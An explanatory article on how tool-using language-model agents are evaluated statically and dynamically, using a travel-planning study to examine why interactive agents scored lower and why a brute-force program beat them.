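# Static and dynamic evaluation of tool-using language-model agents, and why exceptions lower success

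## Tool-using agents and the two ways of testing them

A tool-using agent is a program that connects a large language model, which reads and writes text, to other software that can act, such as a flight database, a payment service or a web search. With these tools, the model can look up fares, choose a flight and pay for it, rather than only describe a booking.

Researchers test tool-using agents in two broad ways. In a static evaluation, the tester fixes in advance what the agent will see, so nothing the agent does changes what it sees next. In a dynamic evaluation, the agent's calls are executed, and it has to continue from whatever comes back, including the results of its own mistakes. Scores are usually lower in dynamic evaluations. *Ask-before-Plan* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a study of travel planning, attributes the gap to exceptions, meaning responses that block or mislead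 the agent's next step. That is plausible, but the two kinds of test also differ in other ways, which are easier to see by following what the model reads at each step.

### The agent loop

The model never runs a tool. It writes out a request for one, and ordinary software does the rest. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, gives the cycle in five steps, and other agents work in much the same way:

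1. The application sends the model the user's request, along with a description of each tool and the arguments it takes.
2. The model replies with a call, that is, the name of a tool and a value for each argument.
3. The application runs the tool.
4. The application sends the whole record back to the model: the original request, the model's call and the tool's response.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model stops calling tools, normally because it has an answer.

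In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the model calls the `get_weather` tool for San Francisco, and the software returns "15 degrees". That text is the only information the model receives about the weather, and this would still be true if the temperature were wrong.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners*, write one turn of the loop as a formula:

$$r_t, a_t = \mathcal{M}(\mathcal{P}, \tau_{t-1}, q)$$

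Here $q$ is the user's request, $\mathcal{P}$ the standing instructions, and $\tau_{t-1}$ the trajectory so far, which holds every earlier call and response. The model $\mathcal{M}$ uses these to produce reasoning $r_t$ and an action $a_t$, usually a tool call. The tool's response $o_t$ then joins the trajectory, and the next turn begins. Static and dynamic testing differ largely in where $\tau$ comes from.

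The reasoning term comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a way of prompting a model to alternate between a thought, an action and an observation. A thought is text that changes nothing outside the model and gets no response from a tool, but it stays in the record and so influences later actions. The model can use a thought to plan, track progress or deal with an exception, like a cook who finds no salt and decides to use soy sauce and pepper instead.

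*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives an agent a memory of its failures. In the original version, the agent attempts the whole task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, the model writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do instead. The environment then resets, and the agent starts again with the note in its context. The memory usually holds one to three notes.

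ReAct and Reflexion combine easily, with ReAct supplying the steps and Reflexion the notes, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still pairs them. However, agents called "Reflexion" do not always start afresh. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, the agent writes a note in the middle of the run, after each invalid call, and the failed call stays in the record.

### One booking, four tests

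Suppose a user wants to fly from Ithaca to Charlotte on 8 March 2022, and the agent has two tools. `FlightSearch(origin, destination, date)` comes from Ask-before-Plan and takes dates in the form 2022-03-08. `BookFlight(flight_number)` is an invention for this illustration. A good run searches, reads that flight F3633405 leaves at 05:38, and books it. Now suppose the model's first call is this one:

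`FlightSearch("Ithaca", "Charlotte", "March 8th")`

The date has the wrong form. What the model reads next depends on the test.

In one-pass generation, the model gets the request and the tool descriptions and writes all its calls in a single reply, before any tool has responded. A grader then compares these calls with the gold calls, which are the ones marked as correct in the benchmark. The bad date spoils only one call, because no later call can use its result. The model also cannot know the flight number, so `BookFlight` must contain a guess or a placeholder. One-pass tests therefore suit tasks whose arguments all appear in the request, such as the travel tasks in Ask-before-Plan. The static agent's prompt there contains a worked example with ten calls for an Ithaca–Charlotte trip, covering hotels, restaurants, driving distances, flights and a budget, and none of the ten needs the result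 of another.

Gold-history evaluation goes step by step, but along a path that somebody else has laid. At each step the agent receives the correct earlier trajectory, which Shen and colleagues mark with a star, and predicts only what comes next:

$$\hat{r}_t, \hat{a}_t = \text{Agent}(\tau^*_{<t})$$

In the flight task, the grader marks the agent's search wrong and the test then discards it. For the second step, the model is given a history in which the search used the right date and returned flight F3633405. Booking that flight is now easy, so the agent can get full credit for the second half of the task even though it got the first half wrong.

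Shen and colleagues reasonably chose this design because their main benchmark, ToolBench, calls real online services, which break down or run out of quota, and they wanted a comparison between models that these failures could not affect. They used it to complement their real-time testing. The design has a drawback that Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2025), in *ToolSandbox*, point out in two other benchmarks with predefined histories. Such a history is "off-policy", meaning that the agent's own choices did not produce it, so the test cannot measure how well the agent does when it has to continue from its own earlier choices.

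A test with recorded responses lets the agent write its calls one at a time but answers them with stored outputs. The tester runs the correct search once, saves the output and replays it later. The effect of the malformed date depends on how the test selects its reply. If the test replays its stored outputs in order, whatever the call, the model receives the list of flights as though "March 8th" had been valid. If the test looks each call up in a table, it finds no match, and the model receives a stock reply such as "no result". That reply only means that the call wasn't recorded, and it may look nothing like the real tool's response to a bad date. Only the replay in order is strictly static, because with a lookup table the agent's call affects which response it gets, though only from those the tester stored.

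In a dynamic evaluation, the bad call goes to the tool, or to a working simulation of it, and the response is added to the record. In Ask-before-Plan, the model would receive a message that its parameters for `FlightSearch` are invalid and need the correct format. It could then resend the date properly, which one-pass and gold-history tests never allow. It may also fail in new ways, such as repeating the same call or skipping the search and booking a made-up flight number, and each mistake stays in its input from then on.

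Even in a dynamic test, an agent does not always receive the error that its tool call caused. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a proposal for the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools), gives the example of a booking tool that rejects past dates. In August 2025, a model requests a flight for 12 December 2024. If the surrounding application catches the error, the model never receives the reason and tries another past date. If the model instead receives a message that dates must be in the future, along with today's date, it changes the year to 2025. *Errors*, a page of the standard's developer documentation, calls the first kind a "protocol error" and the second a "tool error". Two dynamic tests with identical tasks and tools could therefore give different scores just because their software handles errors differently.

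"Static" can mean at least three things. Zhang and colleagues use it for one-pass generation, and Shen and colleagues use it for gold-history evaluation. Lu and colleagues use "static environment" for one where tools keep no state, so one call cannot change what a later call returns. Recorded responses are an extreme case of this, although Lu and colleagues were referring to live web services.

Scores from these designs are not directly comparable. For example, an agent might make the earlier "March 8th" slip but do everything else as well as it can. In the one-pass test, it gets neither call right unless the grader accepts a placeholder for the flight number. With a gold history, it gets one of the two calls right. If the test replays recorded outputs in order and the grader checks only the final booking, the agent passes. In the live loop, it may pass or fail, depending on how it responds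 to the error message.

### Working tools and failing tools

A dynamic test need not contain a single broken tool. *AgentCheck* (2026), which presents a workbench for testing agents, separates benchmarks that measure success when the tools behave from benchmarks that disturb the tools to see whether the agent recovers. The second practice is fault injection: the tester deliberately replaces a tool's normal response with a failure. A dynamic test without it is a clean run. (Clean means only that nobody injected a failure. A live service can still go down by itself.)

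Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, run the same benchmark tasks both ways. Their software sits between the agent and its tools. In a clean run it lets every response through, and in a run with faults it swaps some of them for failures. This makes it possible to measure two different drops:

- the static-to-dynamic drop, which is the static score minus the dynamic score
- the clean-to-failing drop, which is the clean dynamic score minus the score with injected failures.

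The drop in score from a static, one-pass test to a live loop cannot isolate the effect of exceptions, because other things change too. The live loop has a different prompt, and the model has to write a different number of replies and read a different amount of text. The scoring may also change, as may the model, if the researchers trained one agent for the static test and used an untrained one in the loop. Comparing runs in which the tools work with runs in which they fail can keep the model, prompt, tasks and grader the same and change only what the tools return.

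However, comparing a clean run with one in which tools fail can miss the agent's own mistakes. An agent that writes a bad date will do so in both runs, so the mistake lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. An agent that occasionally makes mistakes and can never recover from them would lose a few calls in a static test but whole tasks in the clean run, and failing tools might then lower its score only a little more. An agent that writes perfect calls but gives up at the first timeout would score about the same in the static test and the clean run, but much lower once tools start to fail.

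### Kinds of exception

The first distinction is who caused the exception. Anthropic gives an example of each kind. If the model calls the weather tool without naming a place, it gets an error about the missing location. This is an agent error, which the model can fix by correcting the call. If the weather service itself is down, the model gets a connection error with the code HTTP 500, which signals a server fault. This is a tool failure, and rewording the call will not help. Both errors reach the model as text with an error flag, so it has to read the text to tell them apart.

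Some cases don't fit neatly into either of the two. In ToolSandbox, an agent that tries to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off gets a connection error that looks like an outage, even though the messaging tool is working as designed and the call may be correct. The agent has to turn the service on with a different tool and then send the message again.

Tool failures can also be explicit or silent. An explicit failure comes with an error message, while a silent one looks like a normal response but has wrong or incomplete content. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls silent failures "implicit" and contrasts the web's 404 error with a shop database that reports a negative number of items in stock. A careful reader might catch the negative number. A result that stops halfway can be harder to catch because, as *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026)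 observes, the agent has no error to reflect on.

Chen and colleagues inject six explicit failures (timeouts, rate limits, server errors, login errors, malformed responses and changed interfaces) and three silent ones (partial data, stale values and factual errors). The explicit failures stop the tool from running, so nothing changes and a retry is safe. With the silent ones, the tool runs normally and only the response is false, so an agent that distrusts a garbled confirmation and books again could end up with two seats.

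Lastly, a failure may be transient, so that a retry can clear it, or permanent, so that no retry will. Zhu and colleagues cross this distinction with the previous one, which gives four combinations. For the flight search they might look like this:

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The first search times out and the second returns the flights | Every search returns a 404 error because the provider has closed the service |
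| Silent | The first search returns a list that stops after two flights and the second returns all of them | Every search returns last month's fares as if they were today's |

An agent cannot always tell from a single response whether a fault is transient or permanent. A timeout, for example, looks the same in both cases. In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, ToolMaze, a transient fault affects only the first call to a tool, so one retry clears it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a variant that changes one line of ToolMaze's code so that the silent fault lasts for two calls. The fault is still transient, but an agent that checks a suspicious answer by repeating the call once will get a second bad answer.

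## The travel-planning experiment that compared static and dynamic tool use

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted an agent that would notice when a request was vague and ask for the missing details. For example, a user might ask for a five-day trip from Nashville and forget to name a destination. The researchers split the job into three parts (asking clarifying questions, calling tools to collect travel information, and writing the itinerary) and tested each separately. In the second part, they compared static and dynamic tool use. They explain the gap between the two in a single sentence, so most of the evidence for or against their explanation is in the results, prompts and settings.

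### The task

The dataset has 1,000 dialogues for training and 1,000 for testing. It adapts the requests and tools that Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built for *TravelPlanner*, a benchmark with a closed database of nearly four million travel records. Zhang and colleagues introduced problems into most of the requests by deleting details, such as the departure date, or inserting impossible ones, such as a city that no flight or road reaches. One dialogue in ten has no problems, and the rest are split equally among those with one, two and three. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, then wrote the exchanges in which an assistant asks about each problem and a user resolves it. Each answer from the user starts a new turn, so the test set has 2,800 turns.

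At every turn, the agent has to make all the tool calls that the conversation so far allows. In this part of the experiment, it receives a correct, pre-written conversation and does not have to ask the user anything. It has six tools:

- `AccommodationSearch`, `RestaurantSearch` and `AttractionSearch` each look up one city.
- `FlightSearch` finds flights between two cities on a date.
- `DistanceMatrix` estimates the distance, time and cost between two cities, either by taxi or by the traveller's own car.
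- `BudgetEstimator` works out the lowest possible cost of the whole trip.

The static agent uses one-pass generation, and the dynamic agent works step by step until it calls `Finish()`.

### How the calls are scored

The grader compares two sets. $F$ holds the agent's calls at a given turn and $G$ holds the gold calls, both without duplicates. Three of the measures follow from how far the sets overlap:

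$$P = \frac{|F \cap G|}{|F|}, \qquad R = \frac{|F \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of the agent's calls that are correct, recall $R$ is the share of the gold calls that the agent made, and F1 combines the two. The pass rate is much stricter. A turn passes only if $F = G$, so one missing or extra call fails it. Zhang and colleagues report the share of turns that pass and the share of dialogues in which every turn passes.

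Three of the measures are simpler. "Well-formed" is the percentage of calls without syntax errors. "API match" is the share of tool names in the gold calls that the agent also used, regardless of the arguments. The repeat rate is the percentage of calls that duplicate another. Zhang and colleagues took the well-formed, API-match and correctness measures from *LLMs in the Imaginarium* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) and added the repeat rate and the pass rate.

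The trip from Ithaca to Charlotte in the static prompt has ten gold calls. Suppose an agent looks up hotels, restaurants and attractions in Charlotte, searches for a flight in each direction, and estimates the budget. These six calls are sensible for someone who intends to fly, and all of them are in the gold set, so precision is 1 and recall is 6/10, or 0.6. F1 is 2 × 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.75. The turn still fails because the agent didn't make the other four gold calls, which check the cost of a taxi and of driving in each direction.

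Under these definitions, an agent also seems likely to fail even if it recovers from an error. Suppose it sends `FlightSearch` a badly formed date, reads the error message and then makes all ten gold calls. It has now written eleven different calls, so its recall is 1 and its F1 is about 0.95, but it does not pass because $F$ is not equal to $G$. The scoring software might drop failed calls before it compares the sets, although the well-formed measure only makes sense if badly formed calls count among the agent's calls.

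### The results

Zhang and colleagues tested four static agents and six dynamic ones. All figures are percentages, and the pass rate is averaged over turns.

| Agent | Well-formed | API match | Repeats | Precision | Recall | F1 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Static** | | | | | | | |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 99.9 | 88.9 | 0.07 | 72.8 | 62.0 | 64.7 | 7.1 |
| ToolLLM (LLaMA-2-7B), fine-tuned | 99.7 | 82.9 | 2.4 | 65.9 | 66.1 | 63.3 | 16.3 |
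| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 99.4 | 93.4 | 0.15 | 91.7 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 57.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuned | 100 | 99.3 | 0.04 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 89.0 |
| **Dynamic** | | | | | | | |
| GPT-3.5, ReAct | 66.2 | 33.3 | 14.3 | 42.8 | 15.6 | 21.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5, Reflexion | 70.5 | 42.2 | 11.1 | 44.4 | 18.6 | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5, memory recollection | 73.3 | 45.3 | 9.8 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 24.7 | 1.1 |
| Mistral-7B, ReAct | 49.0 | 50.0 | 11.8 | 58.1 | 24.6 | 32.3 | 1.2 |
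| Mistral-7B, Reflexion | 48.1 | 46.3 | 15.6 | 54.2 | 21.8 | 28.8 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B, memory recollection | 46.9 | 42.4 | 18.1 | 49.0 | 19.5 | 25.6 | 1.3 |

GPT-3.5 gives the fairest comparison, because it is the only model that ran in both settings without extra training. Its F1 fell from 64.7 with a single reply to 21.1 in a ReAct loop, and its pass rate fell from 7.1% (about 199 of the 2,800 turns) to 1.4% (about 39). None of the six dynamic agents got every turn of any dialogue right, and a brute-force program with no language model beat all six.

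Precision and recall together help explain why the ReAct agent's recall was lower. For a single turn, recall divided by precision is the number of different calls the agent made divided by the number of gold calls. With averages this is only approximate, but it suggests that the static GPT-3.5 agent made about 85% as many calls as the gold set contains, and the ReAct agent only about 36%. Even if every one of the ReAct agent's calls had been correct, its recall would have been only about 36%, far below the static agent's 62.0%. By this estimate, making too few calls explains somewhat more than half of the fall in recall, and wrong calls explain the rest.

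Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower dynamic scores to agents being "more likely to fail to handle different exceptions during the interaction". If so, the missing calls should be ones that the agent tried but could not complete, or never reached because an earlier error ended the run. But an agent may also miss calls because it called `Finish()` too early without meeting any exception, and recall is the same in both cases.

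### The exceptions the agents met

The dynamic agent can receive three error messages. The first reports an invalid action, lists the valid ones and warns against adding comments. The second is the invalid-parameters message from the "March 8th" example, which leaves the agent to work out which parameter was wrong. The third appears when the reply begins with a line break or a label such as "Thought" or "Action". The fault is only in the formatting, but the message says the action was "filtered due to content restrictions", which sounds like censorship.

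All three messages describe agent errors. The tools read from a fixed database, and Zhang and colleagues injected no timeouts, outages or false data. Most of the failure types in their step-by-step log are agent errors too. Besides successful calls and finishes, the log has entries for invalid APIs, invalid parameters, syntax errors, null actions (the layout fault), exceeded retry limits, exceeded API limits and runtime errors. A runtime error might be the fault of the software rather than the agent. The paper doesn't define "API limit exceeded", but the limit is unlikely to be the quota of a paid model service, because Mistral-7B also exceeded it while running on the researchers' own graphics card.

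Some searches also find no match even when the agent has made no error. The 1,000 test dialogues contain 617 impossible details, such as a request for a shared room that allows pets in a city with none. A dynamic agent that makes the correct call learns that no such room exists. It should then continue with the other calls, because in this part of the test the pre-written conversation deals with the problem at a later turn. A static agent makes the same call but never reads the response.

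There is decent evidence that agents of this period were bad at using error messages. Using the original version of the TravelPlanner database, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model than GPT-3.5, kept searching for flights on the wrong dates. The database covers 2022, so these searches returned nothing, and the agent stopped planning after repeated failures. Invalid actions made up 37.3% of GPT-4-Turbo's tool-use errors, and loops of repeated actions made up another 6.0%. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since only 0.07% of GPT-3.5's calls were repeats in the static test, compared with 14.3% with ReAct.

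The explanation has some support, but it combines two problems, causing an exception by writing a malformed call and failing to correct the call afterwards. In the static test, 0.1% of GPT-3.5's calls were malformed, compared with 33.8% in the dynamic loop. Failure to recover cannot by itself explain why the first malformed call appeared. The dynamic format may be part of the reason. Each reply must separate its thought from its action, the action must contain exactly one call with no comment, and the text must have no line breaks. The static format only requires one call per line.

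### Notes about past errors

Two of the dynamic methods were meant to improve how the agent handles errors. In Zhang and colleagues' version of Reflexion, the notes the agent writes after invalid calls apply only to the current turn. At the next turn, the user has added one more detail and the agent must repeat most of its calls, so it can easily make the same mistakes and write the same notes again.

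Memory recollection keeps the notes. At step $i$ of turn $t$, the agent chooses its call from the conversation $C_t$, the calls and responses so far $E_t^{i-1}$, and the notes $R_t^i$:

$$f_i = \text{LLM}(C_t, E_t^{i-1}, R_t^i)$$

The agent adds a new note $r_i$ only if the call is invalid. When the turn ends, all the notes carry over to the next turn, which Zhang and colleagues write as $R_{t+1} = R_t$. Memory recollection also saves some time over Reflexion, because the agent does not have to write the same note twice. GPT-3.5 averaged 43.9 seconds per run with memory recollection and 47.8 with Reflexion, though plain ReAct was faster than either at 38.9.

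The notes helped GPT-3.5 a little. Its F1 rose from 21.1 with ReAct to 24.0 with Reflexion and 24.7 with memory recollection, while its repeat rate fell from 14.3% to 9.8%. The share of its steps logged as successful rose from 56.1% to 62.0%, but its pass rate fell from 1.4% to 1.1%.

Mistral-7B's F1 dropped from 32.3 to 28.8 and then to 25.6, and it repeated itself more with each addition to its memory. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its reasoning deteriorates once its input exceeds about 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). This is a sensible guess, but input length is a different cause from exceptions. If long inputs harm the model, a loop will harm it even when every call succeeds, because every response makes the record longer.

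The experiment with notes is also hard to interpret, because a note both tells the agent about an error and lengthens the input, and these two effects may partly cancel out. This experiment was the only part of the study that tried to improve error handling. For GPT-3.5, the best of the methods recovered 3.6 of the 43.6 points of F1 that separate ReAct from the static agent, or about 8%. Exceptions may account for more of the gap than that, since a vague note may leave the error uncorrected.

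### A worked answer in only one of the prompts

Only the static prompt for GPT-3.5 contains the worked Ithaca–Charlotte example. The dynamic prompt describes the same tools, with a sample call for each, but has no example of a complete answer. It instructs the agent to collect the "necessary information" on accommodation, dining, attractions, transportation and budget, and then to finish.

The example matters because the gold calls include some that a reasonable agent could leave out. It shows that the agent should search for flights, taxis and driving routes on every leg, including the journey home, and that the budget tool needs the date of the return trip. Without the example, an agent might find a suitable flight and decide it had enough information on transport. It would then lose recall and fail the turn, even though no exception had occurred.

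The missing example might account for many of the omitted calls, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5's precision also fell from 72.8% to 42.8%, meaning that a larger share of the calls it did make were wrong. However, a full example can also prevent some wrong calls, for instance by showing how to write the dates.

In the itinerary-writing part of the study, the static and dynamic prompts contain the same worked plan. The agents start from a correct record of the tool calls, and the dynamic agents have just one tool, which calculates costs. Here too GPT-3.5 did worse in the loop. It delivered a valid plan in 98.6% of cases when it wrote the plan directly, but in only 68.7% with ReAct and 61.5% with Reflexion. (A valid plan is one in the required data format; only one of the 1,000 direct plans met all the conditions for a good trip.)

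A loop can therefore lower scores even when both prompts have an example. But Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant with no tools, which simply adds "Let's think step by step" to the direct prompt. GPT-3.5's delivery rate fell by 21.1 points to 77.5%, compared with a fall of 29.9 points with ReAct. The model wrote a single reply and received nothing back, so this drop came from the prompt's wording and not from a tool exception. The two differed more on other measures. Plans met 63.7% of common-sense conditions with the direct prompt, 50.0% with the step-by-step wording and 38.0% with ReAct. GPT-3.5 was clearly sensitive to the format of its answer, but it is hard to know how much of this carries over to the tool-calling test.

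### Trained models in one setting and untrained models in the other

The highest static scores come from fine-tuned models, which had additional training on examples of the task. Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B for five passes through a set of conversations paired with their correct calls, but did not fine-tune the dynamic agents. Mistral's F1 scores of 90.1 in the static test and 32.3 with ReAct therefore come from two different versions of the model. The paper reports no result for Mistral without fine-tuning in the static test or with fine-tuning in the dynamic test.

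Zhang and colleagues omitted LLaMA-3-8B, which has the best score of all, from the dynamic results because its context window, the amount of text it can read at once, was too small for the growing record. They also cut each tool response to three items for the models that did run.

Training alone can make a large difference to tool use. Wang and colleagues had models invent situations in which a tool might be useful, call the tool and learn from the results. Without this method, the models they tested, including GPT-4, got only 30% to 60% of calls right. The method helped both when the model read the resulting examples in its prompt and when it trained on them. Mistral-Instruct-7B improved by 46.7%, enough to overtake GPT-4. The tools were different, so this figure does not transfer to travel planning, but the result suggests it would be unwise to attribute Mistral's 57.8-point drop in F1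 to the loop.

Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned models might also have done well in the loop, since they could already choose the right calls. But they had only practised writing all the calls at once, and their training for the tool-calling task included no failed calls or corrections. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) examines this kind of weakness by changing the format of tool responses, returning error codes, or telling the agent mid-task to replace an outdated argument. It reports that agents typically overfit to the standard format for tool responses, meaning that they rely on a familiar layout. A model can be almost perfect at one-pass generation and still mishandle an unfamiliar response.

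### How many steps a trip needs

Zhang and colleagues stopped a dynamic run after 30 steps and allowed at most three retries of an action. Whether 30 steps is generous depends on the number of gold calls, which can be estimated from the worked example.

The ten calls for Ithaca–Charlotte follow a pattern. There are three searches for the city itself (hotels, restaurants and attractions). The trip has two legs, there and back, and each needs a flight search and two distance estimates, one by taxi and one by car. The last call is the budget estimate. If longer trips follow the same pattern, a trip to $k$ cities has $k + 1$ legs and needs

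$$3k + 3(k+1) + 1 = 6k + 4$$

calls. This formula is a derivation from one example, and Zhang and colleagues do not state it themselves. The reference plans in TravelPlanner fit it well, however. Xie and colleagues report two, three and four flight searches for trips of three, five and seven days, which visit one, two and three cities, and one search per city for each of hotels, restaurants and attractions.

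| Trip | Cities | Gold calls | Steps including `Finish()` | Steps left out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| 5 days | 2 | 16 | 17 | 13 |
| 7 days | 3 | 22 | 23 | 7 |

These figures apply once the user has supplied every detail. Earlier turns can need fewer calls. For example, if the user has not given a departure date for a one-city trip, the agent cannot search for flights or estimate the budget, which leaves seven calls.

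Each failed call uses up a step, so a dynamic agent planning a seven-day trip can fail at most seven times and still finish, while the static agent has no comparable limit. With ReAct, only 66.2% of GPT-3.5's calls were well formed. At that rate, it would need about 35 steps on average to complete 23 valid calls, and would run out of steps even if it knew exactly what to do.

GPT-3.5 rarely reached the 30-step limit, though. Its ReAct runs averaged 6.35 steps, and Mistral's averaged 9.97. With an average of 6.35, at most 18% of GPT-3.5's runs could have reached 30 steps, even if all the others had stopped after one. The true share was probably much lower. Given the mix of trips in the test set, a turn with all its details has about 16 gold calls on average, so the typical run ended long before the agent had made the calls it needed.

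The retry limit may have mattered more. Zhang and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of replies, to zero, and they assume that an agent at that setting will consistently repeat its errors. An agent that cannot correct a badly written call soon uses up its three retries and loses the rest of the turn. If this happens on the fourth call of a one-city trip, recall can be no higher than 0.3, even though the agent got only one call wrong. A static agent that made the same mistake would still write the other nine calls and have a recall of 0.9. The drop in recall does reflect a failure to handle an exception, but its size depends on a retry limit that the researchers chose.

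The runs may instead have been short because agents finished early. In TravelPlanner, GPT-4-Turbo recorded an average of 0.8 flight searches per seven-day trip, compared with 4.0 in the reference plans, but 2.5 hotel searches, compared with 3.0. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that agents often fail to collect all the information. Exceptions might still be partly to blame, because the counts come from what the agent wrote in its notebook, and an agent that searches for flights in the wrong year has no results to write down.

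### How much of the gap belongs to exceptions

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports a later experiment with a closer comparison. It tests whether agents choose correctly among three decisions, one of which is to allow an action. In the static condition, the agent receives tool responses that the researchers have selected, while in the interactive condition it retrieves the evidence itself from the same environment. Both conditions use the same cases and the same measure of accuracy, and the answers are balanced so that always allowing the action scores 33.3%.

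With these controls, an agent based on the GLM model scored higher in the interactive condition (83.8%) than in the static one (73.7%). It produced 23 invalid outputs in the static condition and one in the interactive condition. Its static score corresponds to 26 wrong decisions in 99 cases, so invalid outputs could account for nearly all of them. An agent based on Claude had a 22.2-point gap between the conditions, with 5 invalid outputs in the static condition and 24 in the interactive one. The gaps were also much smaller than in another comparison in the same paper, where interactive agents had to construct the action themselves. Whether a model's answers are in the required form can therefore determine which kind of test looks harder.

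The travel-planning study lacks most of these controls. Its 43.6-point drop in F1 for GPT-3.5 combines the effects of agent errors, a missing example, a stricter output format, a growing record and a limit on retries. Mistral's larger drop also includes the effect of training. The researchers did not break any tools, so broken tools did not contribute to either drop.

Exceptions explain some of the gap. A third of GPT-3.5's calls in the loop were malformed, it repeated calls far more often than in the static test, and notes about its errors raised its F1 by 3.6 points. That gain is the study's closest measure of the effect of better error handling, though it also reflects any harm done by the extra text. To determine what caused the other 40 points, Zhang and colleagues would have had to put the worked answer in both prompts, run the same trained model in both settings, and compare runs in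 which the agent met an error with runs of the same tasks in which it did not.

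## Why brute-force search beat the interactive agents

The brute-force program that beat all six dynamic agents takes the information in the conversation and calls every tool, without ever reading a tool's response. Zhang and colleagues included it as an example of a traditional algorithm and describe it only briefly. Its success is weaker evidence about exceptions than it might seem, because the tool-calling task rewards almost exactly what the program does.

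### How the program works

In the example from the static prompt, a user asks for a three-day trip for seven people from Ithaca to Portland, leaving on 8 March 2022. The assistant cannot find a way to reach Portland, so the user chooses Charlotte instead. A brute-force program could deal with this conversation in four steps:

1. It collects the details: Ithaca, Charlotte, 8 March, three days, seven people.
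2. It goes through the six tools and checks whether these details supply every argument that each tool needs.
3. It writes a call for every city and every leg of the journey, which gives the ten gold calls.
4. It stops, whatever the tools return.

Over the whole test set, the program had a precision of 77.2%, a recall of 90.3% and an F1 of 81.9. It passed 45.7% of turns and got every turn right in 22.0% of dialogues. The highest F1 of any dynamic agent was 32.3, and none passed more than 1.4% of turns.

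Dividing recall by precision suggests that the program made about 17% more calls than the gold set contains. Zhang and colleagues do not explain its mistakes, but outdated details are a possible cause. A program that planned for Portland as well as Charlotte would make ten unnecessary calls. One that kept a hotel preference after the user had dropped it would make a wrong call and miss the right one.

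The program ignores tool responses, so it is really a static method and is most comparable to the static agents. Fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B (F1 97.9, pass rate 89.0%) and fine-tuned Mistral-7B (F1 90.1, pass rate 57.6%) beat it. ToolLLM did not, and neither did prompted GPT-3.5, whose F1 was 64.7 even though it read no responses and so had no exceptions to handle. GPT-3.5's best dynamic F1 was 57.2 points below the program's, and 17.2 points of that gap were already present in the static test.

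### Why enumeration suits this task

The gold calls are meant to be all the calls the conversation permits, so a program that lists every permitted call follows the same rule as the grader. It doesn't have to determine what a traveller would want to know.

The tools also make this approach practical. There are only six, they look things up without changing anything, and no call needs another's result. The researchers also did not charge the agents for calls. An unnecessary call lowers precision and fails the turn, but it does no other harm.

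Even so, the program needs to know something about trips. Consider a cruder one that knows which cities and days are involved but not the order of the route. For a trip of $d$ days to $k$ cities, it would search for hotels, restaurants and attractions in all $k+1$ cities, including the traveller's home. It would also request both distance estimates for every ordered pair of cities, and a flight search for every pair on every day. If it also made one correct budget estimate, the total would be

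$$3(k+1) + 2k(k+1) + dk(k+1) + 1.$$

| Trip | Gold calls | Calls by the cruder program | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days, 1 city | 10 | 17 | 58.8% | 74.1 |
| 5 days, 2 cities | 16 | 52 | 30.8% | 47.1 |
| 7 days, 3 cities | 22 | 121 | 18.2% | 30.8 |

The cruder program always has perfect recall, but on the longest trips its F1 is slightly below the best dynamic agent's average. Zhang and colleagues' program did far better than the cruder one, so it almost certainly used the route. Its programmers could build in what to look up, while the dynamic agents had to infer this from the tool descriptions, without a worked answer.

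The program's calls were also all well formed, compared with 46.9% to 73.3% of the dynamic agents' calls. Part of its lead therefore comes from reliable syntax rather than from choosing the right searches.

Reading the responses made the task harder for the dynamic agents and could have helped them very little. LLaMA-3-8B passed 89.0% of turns without seeing any responses, so at most 11% of turns can require an agent to react to one. In the other turns, a response was useful only for correcting the agent's own mistakes, and each one made the record longer.

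Responses matter more in the part of the study where the agent decides whether to ask the user a question. Zhang and colleagues tried a program with fixed rules that searches the log for uncalled tools and for responses showing that a request is impossible, then picks a ready-made question about one of them. It judged correctly whether a question was needed in 70.4% of turns, compared with 47.0% for a prompted GPT-3.5, which had both the log and the conversation, and 99.4% for a fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B.

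### Greedy search and its zero score

Simple search did much worse at writing the itinerary. For this task, Zhang and colleagues adapted Xie and colleagues' greedy search, which builds a plan by choosing options that keep the cost down. It produced a plan in the required format for all 1,000 trips, but none of the plans met all the conditions.

Greedy search scored zero mainly because of the rule that a traveller should not keep eating at the same restaurant. None of its plans met this rule, presumably because it picks the cheapest restaurant for every meal. A plan has to meet every condition to pass, so breaking this rule alone made every plan fail.

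On other conditions, the greedy plans were often better than a language model's. At least 99% of them stayed within budget at every difficulty level, compared with no more than 8% of GPT-3.5's plans, even when GPT-3.5 had tool results from the fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B. Xie and colleagues had also found that their best agent met fewer of the user's explicit requirements than greedy search did.

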